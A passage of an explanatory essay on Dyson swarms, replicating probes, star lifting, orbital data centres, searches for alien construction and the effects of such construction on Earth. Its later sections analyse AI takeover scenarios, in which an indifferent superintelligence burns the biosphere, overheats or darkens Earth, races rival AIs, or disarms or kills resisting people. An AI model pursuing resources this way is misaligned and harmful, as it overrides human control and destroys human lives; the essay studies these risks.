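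### Keeping the collectors in place

Very light collectors need careful control because sunlight pushes on them. For a sheet that absorbs all the light hitting it, this push balances the Sun's gravity at about 0.8 grams per square metre, so the sheet can hover without orbiting. The iron film above is ten times too heavy to hover, so it would have to orbit. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that a simple bubble of hovering reflectors is unstable, but that a dense enough cloud of them could in principle stabilise itself.

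Orbiting collectors have to avoid each other. Sandberg considers a ring of square foil sheets at Earth's distance from the Sun, each as thick as kitchen foil. The ring is stable only if each sheet is at least 4.9 kilometres across, and a serious disturbance grows within about one orbit. Fragments from one collision could cause others, as people already fear with satellites around Earth. *Ground to Dust* (2025) examines such cascades in swarms around stars.

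This is a bigger problem for an abandoned swarm than for one controlled by a superintelligence. The collectors would have plenty of power for steering, and steering them all seems physically possible. But the builder would have to keep managing them after putting them in orbit.

### Probes to other galaxies

A replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. One probe could restart the process around another star, so the builder wouldn't have to send a fleet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that does the copying, including its AI, weighs 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that runs on sunlight and makes more acorns. They also give an upper limit of 500 tonnes, based on a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

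Machinery near the Sun would launch the probes, perhaps with long electromagnetic guns, so they wouldn't need fuel to set off. They would need it to stop. The rocket equation, adjusted for speeds near that of light, is:

Δv = *c* tanh(*k* ln(m₀/m₁))

Δv is the change in speed, *c* is the speed of light, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after the burn, and *k* measures how efficiently the rocket uses propellant. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg take *k* to be 0.084. Stopping from 80% of light speed requires a starting mass about 450,000 times the final one, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of nearly 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

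| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The final column assumes that a complete swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that power. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them gradually relative to the galaxies they are approaching. The same expansion limits the reachable universe, the galaxies that a spacecraft leaving now could ever reach.

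The six-hour estimate for powering the launches depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With the 500-tonne replicator, it would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. That is still short compared with the journeys, but a builder would have a much stronger reason to finish the swarm first. With the 30-gram replicator there is little need to, because a swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light could power the fusion launch in 25 days.

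Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. Even a tiny grain of dust could destroy a probe at 99% of light speed, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the amount of dust. They calculate about 31 per galaxy for the longest trips and round this up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise the calculated number from 31 to about 7 × 10^14, and they accept that journeys beyond our local group of galaxies would then be problematic. Trips to nearby stars would be much less affected, so this uncertainty has little effect on whether a builder could use the solar system.

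### Taking matter from the Sun

The Sun contains more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and most of that is hydrogen. An AI planning for the very long term might prefer to save this hydrogen and use it as fuel more slowly than the Sun does. An AI that wanted as much matter as possible would also eventually have to take material from the Sun.

Star lifting is the removal of matter from a star, either to use the matter or to make the star burn more slowly. Removing mass lowers the pressure in the core, which slows fusion. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a method in which particles at the Sun's visible surface gain enough energy to escape its gravity. It simulates removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, which would take about 1% of the Sun's power, gathered by collectors made with 0.7% of Mercury's mass.

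At that rate, the Sun would lose about 2.5% of its mass in a billion years. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) finds that more aggressive schemes could reduce a star like the Sun to a red dwarf, a small, dim star that lasts for trillions of years. Combining several techniques might extend the star's life to around 50 trillion years, over 3,500 times the current age of the universe.

The Sun is a far less convenient source of building material than a planet. Lifting a kilogram from its surface takes about 190 billion joules, roughly 20,000 times as much as on Mercury. A perfectly efficient machine using all the Sun's light could lift one Mercury's mass of gas about every five years, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. Taking the whole Sun apart in this way would require at least 20 million years of its output.

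Fusion might make the work faster, because a builder with its own reactors would not be limited to the energy in sunlight. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun, though the builder would still have to get rid of the heat. Nobody knows how to build a reactor that runs on ordinary hydrogen, as the Sun does. Present designs mostly use deuterium and tritium, which fuse much more easily but are much scarcer.

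Star lifting is therefore more relevant to what an AI might eventually want than to what it could do in its first century. The 2026 study proposes using it to keep Earth habitable for longer, so it wouldn't necessarily be bad for the planet.

### Companies' plans for computing in orbit

Companies are already planning to use more of the Sun's energy for AI. *When to compute in space* (2025) says that Google bases its case for orbital computing on the Sun's enormous output. But it also says that researchers still lack the measures to determine when a data centre in orbit is better than one on the ground.

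SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026, it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch a million solar-powered data-centre satellites. SpaceX called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" in its application, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The FCC invited comments on the application in a February notice (FCC, 2026), and SpaceX answered its critics in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

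The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Their concerns included collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites. SpaceX promised extra measures against debris, such as testing satellites in low orbits before raising them. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the company must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040. SpaceX expects to begin as early as 2028.

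Other companies have smaller plans. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists FCC applications from the startup Starcloud for up to 88,000 satellites and from Blue Origin for 51,600. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, 2026). The satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time. Google has arranged further launches for early 2029 (Bonk, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*, 2026). Google's design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), suggests that terawatts of computing could eventually fit into the band of low orbits that stays in nearly constant sunlight.

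These are serious plans, but they are tiny next to a Dyson swarm. Each SpaceX satellite would have a peak power of up to 250 kilowatts, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). A million of them would produce at most 2.5 × 10^11 watts, a little over 1% of humanity's 2019 energy use. The Sun's output is about 1.5 × 10^15 times greater. On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, the constellation alone would score 0.54, below humanity's 0.73 in 2019.

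SpaceX's application also specifies 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. If the company added that amount every year, it would need almost 4 × 10^15 years to match the Sun's power output, about 280,000 times the age of the universe. If it instead started with the full million satellites and doubled its capacity every eight months, it would need about 34 years. To sustain that growth, the factories making the satellites would have to build more factories from material in space, but these companies still plan to launch their hardware from Earth.

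## What searches for alien construction show

Nobody has observed what a superintelligence does with stars, but the Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and other intelligences may have faced that decision long ago. If they usually build on an astronomical scale, and some arose early enough, astronomers should be able to see the results. This would be true even if the builders were machines that had destroyed their makers, since such machines would leave the same traces. The idea that AI tends to kill its creators therefore can't, by itself, explain why astronomers haven't found any traces.

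Builders are hard to miss because, as Dyson pointed out, the starlight they use ends up as infrared waste heat. For a complete swarm of radius *r* around a star of luminosity *L*, the temperature is about:

T = (*L* / 4πσ*r*²)^¼

A swarm around the Sun would have a temperature of 630 K at Mercury's distance, 390 K at Earth's and 170 K at Jupiter's. Objects at these temperatures radiate mostly in infrared, so a star with a swarm would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared.

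There has also been plenty of time for aliens to build. A probe moving at 1% of light speed could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between this opportunity and the lack of any sign of aliens. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked where everybody was.

### Searches for swarms around single stars

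In *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, Carrigan (2008) used data from IRAS, an infrared satellite that scanned 96% of the sky in 1983. He started with 11,224 sources that had usable spectra and kept those with temperatures between 100 and 600 K. He then removed sources that looked natural. Dying stars are the main source of false positives because they are surrounded by warm dust, but the dust often leaves recognisable features in the spectrum.

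Sixteen weak candidates survived, and Carrigan found only three of them especially interesting. The best match has a temperature of 376 K. If it is as luminous as the Sun, it is about 137 light-years away. But it could be a red giant about 6,500 light-years away and 2,000 times as luminous as the Sun. One catalogue lists it as a carbon star, a common type of dusty giant.

Carrigan's survey could in principle have detected a complete swarm around a Sun-like star out to 300 parsecs, a region with about a million such stars. But a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe, would be slightly hotter than the temperature range he searched. He also dropped 43 sources because their spectra didn't match a simple heat source well, and noted that they could still be swarms.

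Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, used newer surveys that could detect partial swarms. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs and reported seven candidates. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and their infrared light was consistent with swarms capturing 7% to 17% of the starlight.

Young stars often have warm dust around them, which gives off infrared light, but Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Hephaistos* that the seven stars were ordinary mature M dwarfs. The infrared light could instead have come from something behind them. WISE, the satellite that measured it, had low resolution at these wavelengths, so it could easily have merged the light of a star with that of a distant galaxy.

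Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, used radio surveys to find radio sources close to three of the stars. M dwarfs rarely emit detectable, steady radio waves, so this was the first hint that other objects were contaminating the observations. Their follow-up, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025), identified one source as a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from its star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

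Ren, Garrett and colleagues then checked whether the infrared light was centred on the other stars (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026). They found no clear sign of contamination for candidate D. But much sharper images of D and E, taken by the James Webb Space Telescope in 2025, showed a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star.

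Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that these galaxies produce the excess infrared light. A swarm at the estimated temperature would be within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star. At the distance of these stars, one arcsecond is more than 200 times that distance, so even Webb's images would show star and swarm as a single point. The spectra also place the infrared sources billions of light-years away.

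| Candidate | Distance (parsecs) | Starlight a swarm would capture | Result of follow-up by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 143 | 8% | Background galaxy suspected |
| B | 212 | 7% | Background galaxy very likely |
| C | 219 | 14% | Background galaxy very likely |
| D | 212 | 16% | Background galaxy confirmed |
| E | 275 | 8% | Background galaxy confirmed |
| F | 265 | 17% | Unclear, with marginal signs of a galaxy |
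| G | 250 | 13% | Background galaxy confirmed |

Such close alignments are rare, but picking the seven strangest stars out of 5 million will turn up rare things. Candidate D also shows that the archival method can miss a galaxy. Korn and colleagues studied three more stars with weaker infrared signals, and Ren and colleagues found no clear contamination in one of them, candidate I. Given the galaxy missed at D, that is little reason to suspect a swarm.

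If none of the 5 million stars has a swarm, and the search could detect every swarm of the kind it targeted, then fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one, at 95% confidence. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain about 60,000 swarms. The result is much stronger evidence against a builder that has spread across the galaxy. If such a builder had enclosed one star in a thousand, the sample should have included about 5,000 swarms.

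### Searches of whole galaxies

A builder that spread through another galaxy would change the appearance of billions of stars. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) describes an earlier search of about 100,000 galaxies with the WISE infrared telescope. The search found no galaxy in which swarms of structures around stars were turning 85% of the starlight into infrared, and it set weaker limits on swarms that convert a smaller share.

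This search could miss construction around most of a galaxy's stars. By one estimate that Lacki cites, stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97% of starlight. A builder could therefore enclose every star no brighter than the Sun and reduce its galaxy's light by only about 3%. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would want the bright stars too, so the search is better at detecting that kind of AI than one with more modest aims.

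Lacki looked for galaxies hidden behind screens of artificial dust. The dust grains would work as tiny antennas that absorb starlight. Such a galaxy would be bright in microwaves and only about a degree warmer than the 2.7 K background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Lacki checked a catalogue from the Planck satellite and found no source with the right spectrum. The search covered about 3 million galaxies.

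He concludes that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist within the observable Universe". The count alone doesn't support a claim that strong. Finding none in 3 million galaxies implies that at most about one galaxy in a million has such a society, but the observable universe has at least 100 billion galaxies, so many could still exist. We also see the farthest galaxies in his sample as they were about two billion years ago, so we couldn't detect anything built there since.

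### If builders are rare or far away

The simplest explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilisations is that intelligence hardly ever arises. People often resist this explanation because multiplying plausible estimates for each stage, from habitable planets to technology, can predict many civilisations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that this prediction comes from using single numbers for quantities nobody knows.

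"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy galaxy of 100 billion stars, where life must pass through nine stages to produce a civilisation. If each stage has a 10% chance, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations. If each chance is instead equally likely to be anything from zero to 20%, the average is still 100, but there is more than a one-in-five chance that the galaxy has none, because a few very low chances can bring the expected number close to zero. Real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how life begins. On the paper's estimates, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is between 39% and 85%.

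Robin Hanson and three co-authors proposed in 2021 that expanding civilisations exist but haven't reached us. Their "grabby aliens" spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

The argument starts from humanity's early arrival in the history of the universe. If intelligence requires *n* very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life, the chance that a planet completes them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, after which nobody like us can appear.

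Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which expanders appear from the date at which humans did. The expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no alien regions in the sky, which suggests that expanders travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. If they were slow, their light would reach us long before they did. For a civilisation that began expanding a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning time would be:

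- 1 billion years if it spreads at 50% of light speed
- 250 million years at 80%
- 10 million years at 99%

Hanson and colleagues estimate that "grabby" aliens, which expand and build, already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. So we could see no alien construction even if these civilisations fill nearly half the universe. The weak point is the claim that humanity appeared early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support intelligent life, the timing of our appearance may need no special explanation. The model also doesn't settle whether most civilisations expand. But if others have existed in our own galaxy without expanding, Hanson and colleagues calculate that only about one civilisation in 10,000 can become grabby.

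### If builders hide or their work falls apart

Aliens may exist but choose not to build, or hide what they build, perhaps for fear of one another. A builder could make its swarm colder and fainter by moving it outwards. Moving a complete swarm from Mercury's distance to Jupiter's would also raise the maximum share of sunlight it could turn into useful work from about 89% to 97%, but the swarm would need 180 times the area. Lacki searched for cold structures partly because he thinks builders might prefer them for their efficiency, even if they weren't hiding.

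This explanation requires almost every civilisation to behave the same way, because if thousands arose, a single ambitious one could fill the galaxy. Lacki finds it hard to believe that any ban on expansion could hold among completely alien societies for billions of years. The explanation works better if only a few civilisations have ever existed, but then their rarity would explain much of why we don't see alien construction.

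Old swarms might also have disappeared. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki calculates how long a swarm would last after its steering failed. The typical time before one element hits another is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. At Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, that time is about ten years for a swarm blocking 10% of the light and about 10,000 years for one blocking 0.01%. After that, a cascade of collisions can destroy the rest. Carefully arranged orbits could delay the first collisions, but the gravity of planets or companion stars can make the orbits cross within millions of years.

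If swarms fall apart soon after maintenance stops, many could have been built without leaving ruins for us to find. Suppose 10,000 had been built in the Milky Way over the past 10 billion years, and each was maintained for a million years. On average, only one would be working today. But this doesn't explain why we see no swarms from builders that last, and a superintelligence trying to protect its goals would have a strong reason to keep its swarm in repair.

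### Whether builders might be waiting for a colder universe

In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might be dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons. It assumes that a civilisation wants to do as much computing as possible and doesn't mind when the computing happens.

The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information into surroundings at temperature *T*:

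E = *k*T ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Some computing can avoid erasing anything, but a computer that corrects its own errors has to get rid of information about them. Each erasure takes less energy at lower temperatures.

| Surroundings | Temperature (K) | Minimum energy per bit (joules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A room on Earth | 300 | 3 × 10^−21 |
| Deep space today | 2.7 | 3 × 10^−23 |
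| Deep space in the far future | about 3 × 10^−30 | 3 × 10^−53 |

The last temperature is a minimum set by the accelerating expansion of the universe. By the time the universe cools to it, the energy needed to erase a bit will have fallen by a factor of about 10^30, so a fixed store of energy could erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

Reaching that temperature would take more than a trillion years, so the hypothesis requires an extremely patient agent. The background temperature will eventually fall by about one part in 17 billion each year, and an agent that discounts the future faster than that would do better not to wait. A yearly risk of losing everything has the same effect as discounting, so the agent would also need an almost perfect defence against accidents and thieves.

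Even if the hypothesis is right, sleepers would have reason to act before they sleep, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach and stars are burning fuel that could be saved. Sandberg and colleagues accept that sleepers would want to prevent large losses, and that continuing waste on a cosmic scale would count against the hypothesis. A superintelligence that planned to wait before using resources might therefore still dismantle planets now and store the material.

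Charles Bennett, a pioneer of the physics of computing, replied with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in 2019. They argue that the hypothesis misapplies Landauer's principle. A computer must get rid of entropy, roughly the disorder that comes with discarded information. This takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit only if the computer releases the entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature *T*, and it can put the entropy elsewhere.

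A computer with a very long memory tape filled with zeros can clear an unwanted bit by swapping it with one of the zeros, which in principle takes no energy. Each swap uses up one zero, and the number of zeros is the same whether the universe is hot or cold. Bennett and colleagues point out that the universe today has vast amounts of matter far from maximum entropy, which can absorb entropy in a similar way, one bit for one bit. Waiting does not improve that ratio, so a civilisation can be active now without giving up the computing that Sandberg and colleagues wanted to save.

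This seems a decisive reply to the claim that sleeping is physically advantageous. A civilisation might still sleep for some other reason, but not to gain the factor of 10^30. The reply doesn't weaken the case for gathering matter, which would be valuable both as a source of energy and as a place to put entropy.

### How much an empty sky reveals about motives

The searches are evidence about what advanced intelligences want only if there were some to observe. Suppose one theory is that 90% of them build visibly, another is that 10% do, and someone gives each theory a 50% chance before looking. If advanced intelligences arise independently and the expected number in the searched region is *N*, the probability of seeing no construction is e^(−0.9*N*) on the first theory and e^(−0.1*N*) on the second.

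| Expected number of intelligences, *N* | Chance of an empty sky if most build | Chance if few build | Updated probability that most build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 41% | 90% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 49.8% |

An empty sky almost rules out the theory that most alien intelligences build if we expected ten of them, but it barely changes the theory's probability if we expected only 0.01. In that case, we would expect an empty sky whether or not most intelligences build.

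Nobody knows *N*, so a fairer test spreads the probability over different values. The empty sky is then mostly evidence about how often intelligences arise. If *N* is equally likely to be 10 or 0.01, the empty sky lowers the probability that most intelligences build from 50% to 42%, but raises the probability that intelligences are rare from 50% to 84%.

The searches are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would want to build around stars. They would become stronger evidence if astronomers found that life, and especially complex life, had begun independently on many planets. A larger *N* would then be more plausible, and a lack of builders would be a less likely explanation for the missing swarms.

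## What the construction would do to Earth

An AI that set out to enclose the Sun would probably start on Earth, because the factories, mines and power stations are here. The first harm to people would then come from industry on the ground, followed by the loss of sunlight and later, if at all, the dismantling of Earth. Simple physics is enough to estimate the temperatures in each case, but estimating how far an AI would let its industry grow on Earth before moving it into space takes judgement.

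### Waste heat

Almost all the energy machines use becomes heat, and Earth, like Mercury, has to get hotter to radiate more of it into space.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which we can call S, and radiates the same amount. Seen from space, it glows like an object at 255 K. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so if industry adds W watts of heat, Earth comes back into balance at:

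T = 255 K × (1 + W/S)^¼

Humanity's energy use in 2019 would have to double about 13 times for the waste heat to equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which it radiates heat to space, would then be 303 K, a rise of nearly 50 K.

The atmosphere traps heat, which keeps the ground about 33 K warmer than 255 K. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, apply the same reasoning to the surface. If the atmosphere keeps trapping heat as effectively as it does now, the surface temperature rises in the same proportion. Their formula gives the waste heat needed to reach each of the three thresholds they discuss, at warming of about 6, 12 and 42 K.

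| Surface warming | Possible result | Waste heat (watts) | Doublings of 2019 energy use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 K | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | 1.0 × 10^16 | 9.1 |
| 12 K | Much of Earth is too hot for humans and most other mammals | 2.1 × 10^16 | 10.2 |
| 42 K | Earth begins to lose its water | 8.7 × 10^16 | 12.2 |
| 54 K | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^17 | 12.7 |

The first two thresholds come from studies of ecosystems and heat stress and are much less certain than the physics. The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere as the planet heats up.

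Waste heat now warms Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree. It comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 360 years to produce enough waste heat to warm Earth by 12 K. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of his time, heat from human energy use would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in under two centuries. An AI that doubled Earth's energy use every year would pass the 12 K threshold in about ten years, plus whatever time the oceans took to warm up.

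Balbi and Lingam also calculate that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable when its civilisation reaches about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which looks too low. A score of 0.9 means 10^15 watts, which would warm Earth by only about 0.6 K by their own formula. The 12 K threshold corresponds to a score of 1.03.

The amount of heating also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power adds all its heat to the planet, while solar panels on the ground add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27 K and provide at most 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Beaming extra power down from space would heat Earth much as nuclear power does.

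Heat would eventually become a problem for the AI as well. If its machines could work at a surface temperature of 400 K, it could keep expanding for about four doublings after much of Earth became too hot for people. That would give it about 15 times more power. The Sun's output is a billion times greater than that, so an AI that wanted the Sun's energy would have to move most of its industry off Earth anyway, but it might do so too late to protect people.

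### Land, air and living things

People might run out of land before the heat became unbearable. Sunlight on land averages roughly 190 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. Covering all land with 25%-efficient panels would supply about 380 times humanity's 2019 energy use. An AI that relied on these panels would run out of land after energy use had doubled eight or nine times from that level, before reaching the 6 K threshold. It might begin with deserts, but it would not need farms, breathable air or clean water, so it would have little reason of its own to spare farmland or limit pollution.

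Living things are also fuel. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the regions model, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere to speed up its other projects. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, since all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release some 2 × 10^22 joules, or about eight days of the sunlight that falls on land.

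The energy in the biosphere would be worth having early on, since it equals about 36 years of human energy use at the 2019 rate. But the Sun gives off the same amount in about 50 millionths of a second. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use both, since the biosphere is a "cheap lunch" in the sense of his theorem. But the biosphere holds so little energy by comparison that even a slight concern for living things would outweigh the gain from using it.

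Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is more important and more plausible than harm from a Dyson sphere. The timing supports his view, since much of Earth becomes too hot for people after about 10 doublings of energy use, while capturing the Sun's whole output takes 44. Ordinary power stations and factories could do this damage without self-replicating machines on Mercury.

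But an AI could avoid most of this harm by moving into space early. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, so it doesn't require overheating Earth. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. An AI racing a rival could gain a much larger share of the resources by being a few days faster, and might be unwilling to slow down to protect anyone.

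In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also treats industrial expansion as the default cause of death if the AIs have no motive to keep people alive. Allowing for the chance that they do have one, he estimates that if AIs took over, industrial expansion would have about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. These are personal guesses, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

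One of the mechanisms he mentions is boiling the oceans, which would take around 4 × 10^27 joules. Even if waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight and none of the extra heat escaped, boiling them would take about a thousand years, and people without shelter would die of heat long before then. Greenblatt adds that an AI could destroy the biosphere and still keep people alive in shelters, so an uninhabitable Earth would not necessarily mean human extinction.

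Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that industry would kill people incidentally, because people would fight back. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. He has a point, since ten doublings would probably take years and everyone would notice. Resistance would not save people if they cannot stop the AI. But an AI that expected resistance might disarm or kill people before it built much, in which case the construction would not be the cause of their deaths.

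### A swarm between Earth and the Sun

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block all of Earth's direct sunlight. At the eight-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm would grow from covering 1% of the Sun to all of it in under four and a half years. Whether Earth then froze would depend on what the AI did with the energy.

Suppose the AI used all the sunlight it captured for computing, so that all the energy left the swarm as infrared light. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) covers this case, in which a full sphere gives off exactly as much power as its star. Earth would receive as much power as it does today, but from a source at about 630 K. It now reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared, so its radiating temperature would rise from 255 K to about 279 K. The surface might not warm by as much, because the atmosphere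 would absorb a lot of the infrared before it reached the ground. Only a climate model could show the final surface temperature, but Earth would not freeze solid.

Earth would be dark, however, because less than a ten-billionth of the swarm's light would be at wavelengths that plants can use. Crops and forests would die, along with the ocean algae that support most marine life. People could try growing food under lamps, but eight billion people need about 8 × 10^11 watts of food energy. If crops turned 1% of the light into food, the lamps would have to give off more than four times as much power as humanity used in 2019. Most people would starve unless the AI helped.

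If the AI instead sent energy out of the solar system, for example by launching probes or beaming power to another star, Earth would be cold as well as dark. Lifting matter out of the Sun's gravity also stores energy that would otherwise become heat. If the AI sent away the third of the sunlight that Armstrong and Sandberg count as usable power, and the rest came out as heat, Earth's radiating temperature would be about 252 K (−21 °C).

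If no heat from the swarm reached Earth, the planet would eventually cool to about 34 K, kept that warm only by radioactivity in its rocks. The air would freeze. Water deep under the ice would stay liquid for a very long time, but that would do little to help people survive.

Soares says that the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, but this is true only if the AI sends away or stores much of the energy. His wider conclusion doesn't depend on freezing, because darkness alone would kill most life on the surface. An AI could avoid this harm by leaving a gap in the sphere that lets sunlight reach Earth, or by replacing the missing light artificially.

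### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

Beyond Earth's orbit, a swarm would leave the sunlight alone and trap heat instead. Earth would still get light from the Sun, plus infrared from collectors in every direction. Suppose a complete swarm at *R* times Earth's distance from the Sun turns all the sunlight into heat, and Earth absorbs everything that reaches it. Ignoring the atmosphere, Earth's temperature would be:

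T = 394 K × (1/4 + 1/*R*²)^¼

The 1/4 represents direct sunlight, which would keep Earth at 279 K by itself. The other term is the heat from the swarm.

| Position of a complete swarm | Temperature of the swarm | Rise in Earth's temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just outside Earth's orbit | 394 K | 138 K |
| Mars's distance | 320 K | 80 K |
| 2.13 times Earth's distance | 270 K | 48 K |
| Jupiter's distance | 173 K | 10 K |
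| Neptune's distance | 72 K | 0.3 K |

The most detailed study of the problem is *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), in which Peters examined whether a swarm of solar panels could stay cool enough to work without making Earth uninhabitable. Panels lose efficiency as they heat up, so a larger, cooler swarm would be more efficient but need more material. According to pv magazine, he calculated that a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a temperature of around 400 K and an efficiency limit of 25%.

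His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond Mars. It would cover 22% of the sky around the Sun, turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. A partial swarm traps much less heat than a complete one because most of the heat escapes through the gaps. The panels would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

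Accounts of the study disagree about the location of the swarm that would warm Earth by 140 K, the study's most quoted figure. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* attributes the rise to a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit, while Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts the swarm inside. The paper's abstract doesn't give the figure, but the formula above strongly suggests that Universe Today is right. A swarm just outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 138 K. One inside the orbit could pass on no more power than the Sun gives off, so it could raise Earth's radiating temperature by at most about 24 K.

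Peters concludes that only a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth persist while keeping the panels cool enough. He adds that Earth would need a system to control its temperature, which would otherwise rise by 140 K. Such control would be extremely difficult inside a complete sphere near Earth's orbit. A sunshade could block heat from one direction, but the whole sky would be at 394 K, so Earth would need something closer to a planet-sized refrigerator.

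Putting the swarm farther from the Sun would help much more, and an AI might prefer that anyway because colder collectors are more efficient. With the swarm at Jupiter's distance, Earth would keep its daylight but still warm by roughly 10 K, close to the level at which much of the planet becomes too hot for people. To prevent this, the AI would have to cool Earth slightly or leave some gaps in the swarm.

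### Taking Earth apart

Dismantling Earth would kill everyone still on it, but an AI that wanted only a swarm would have better places to mine. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes 63 million joules, according to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*. That is more than for any other rocky planet:

| Body | Energy to lift a kilogram (millions of joules) | Mass (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
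| Asteroid belt | about 0 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Moon | 3 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Mercury | 9 | 3 × 10^23 |
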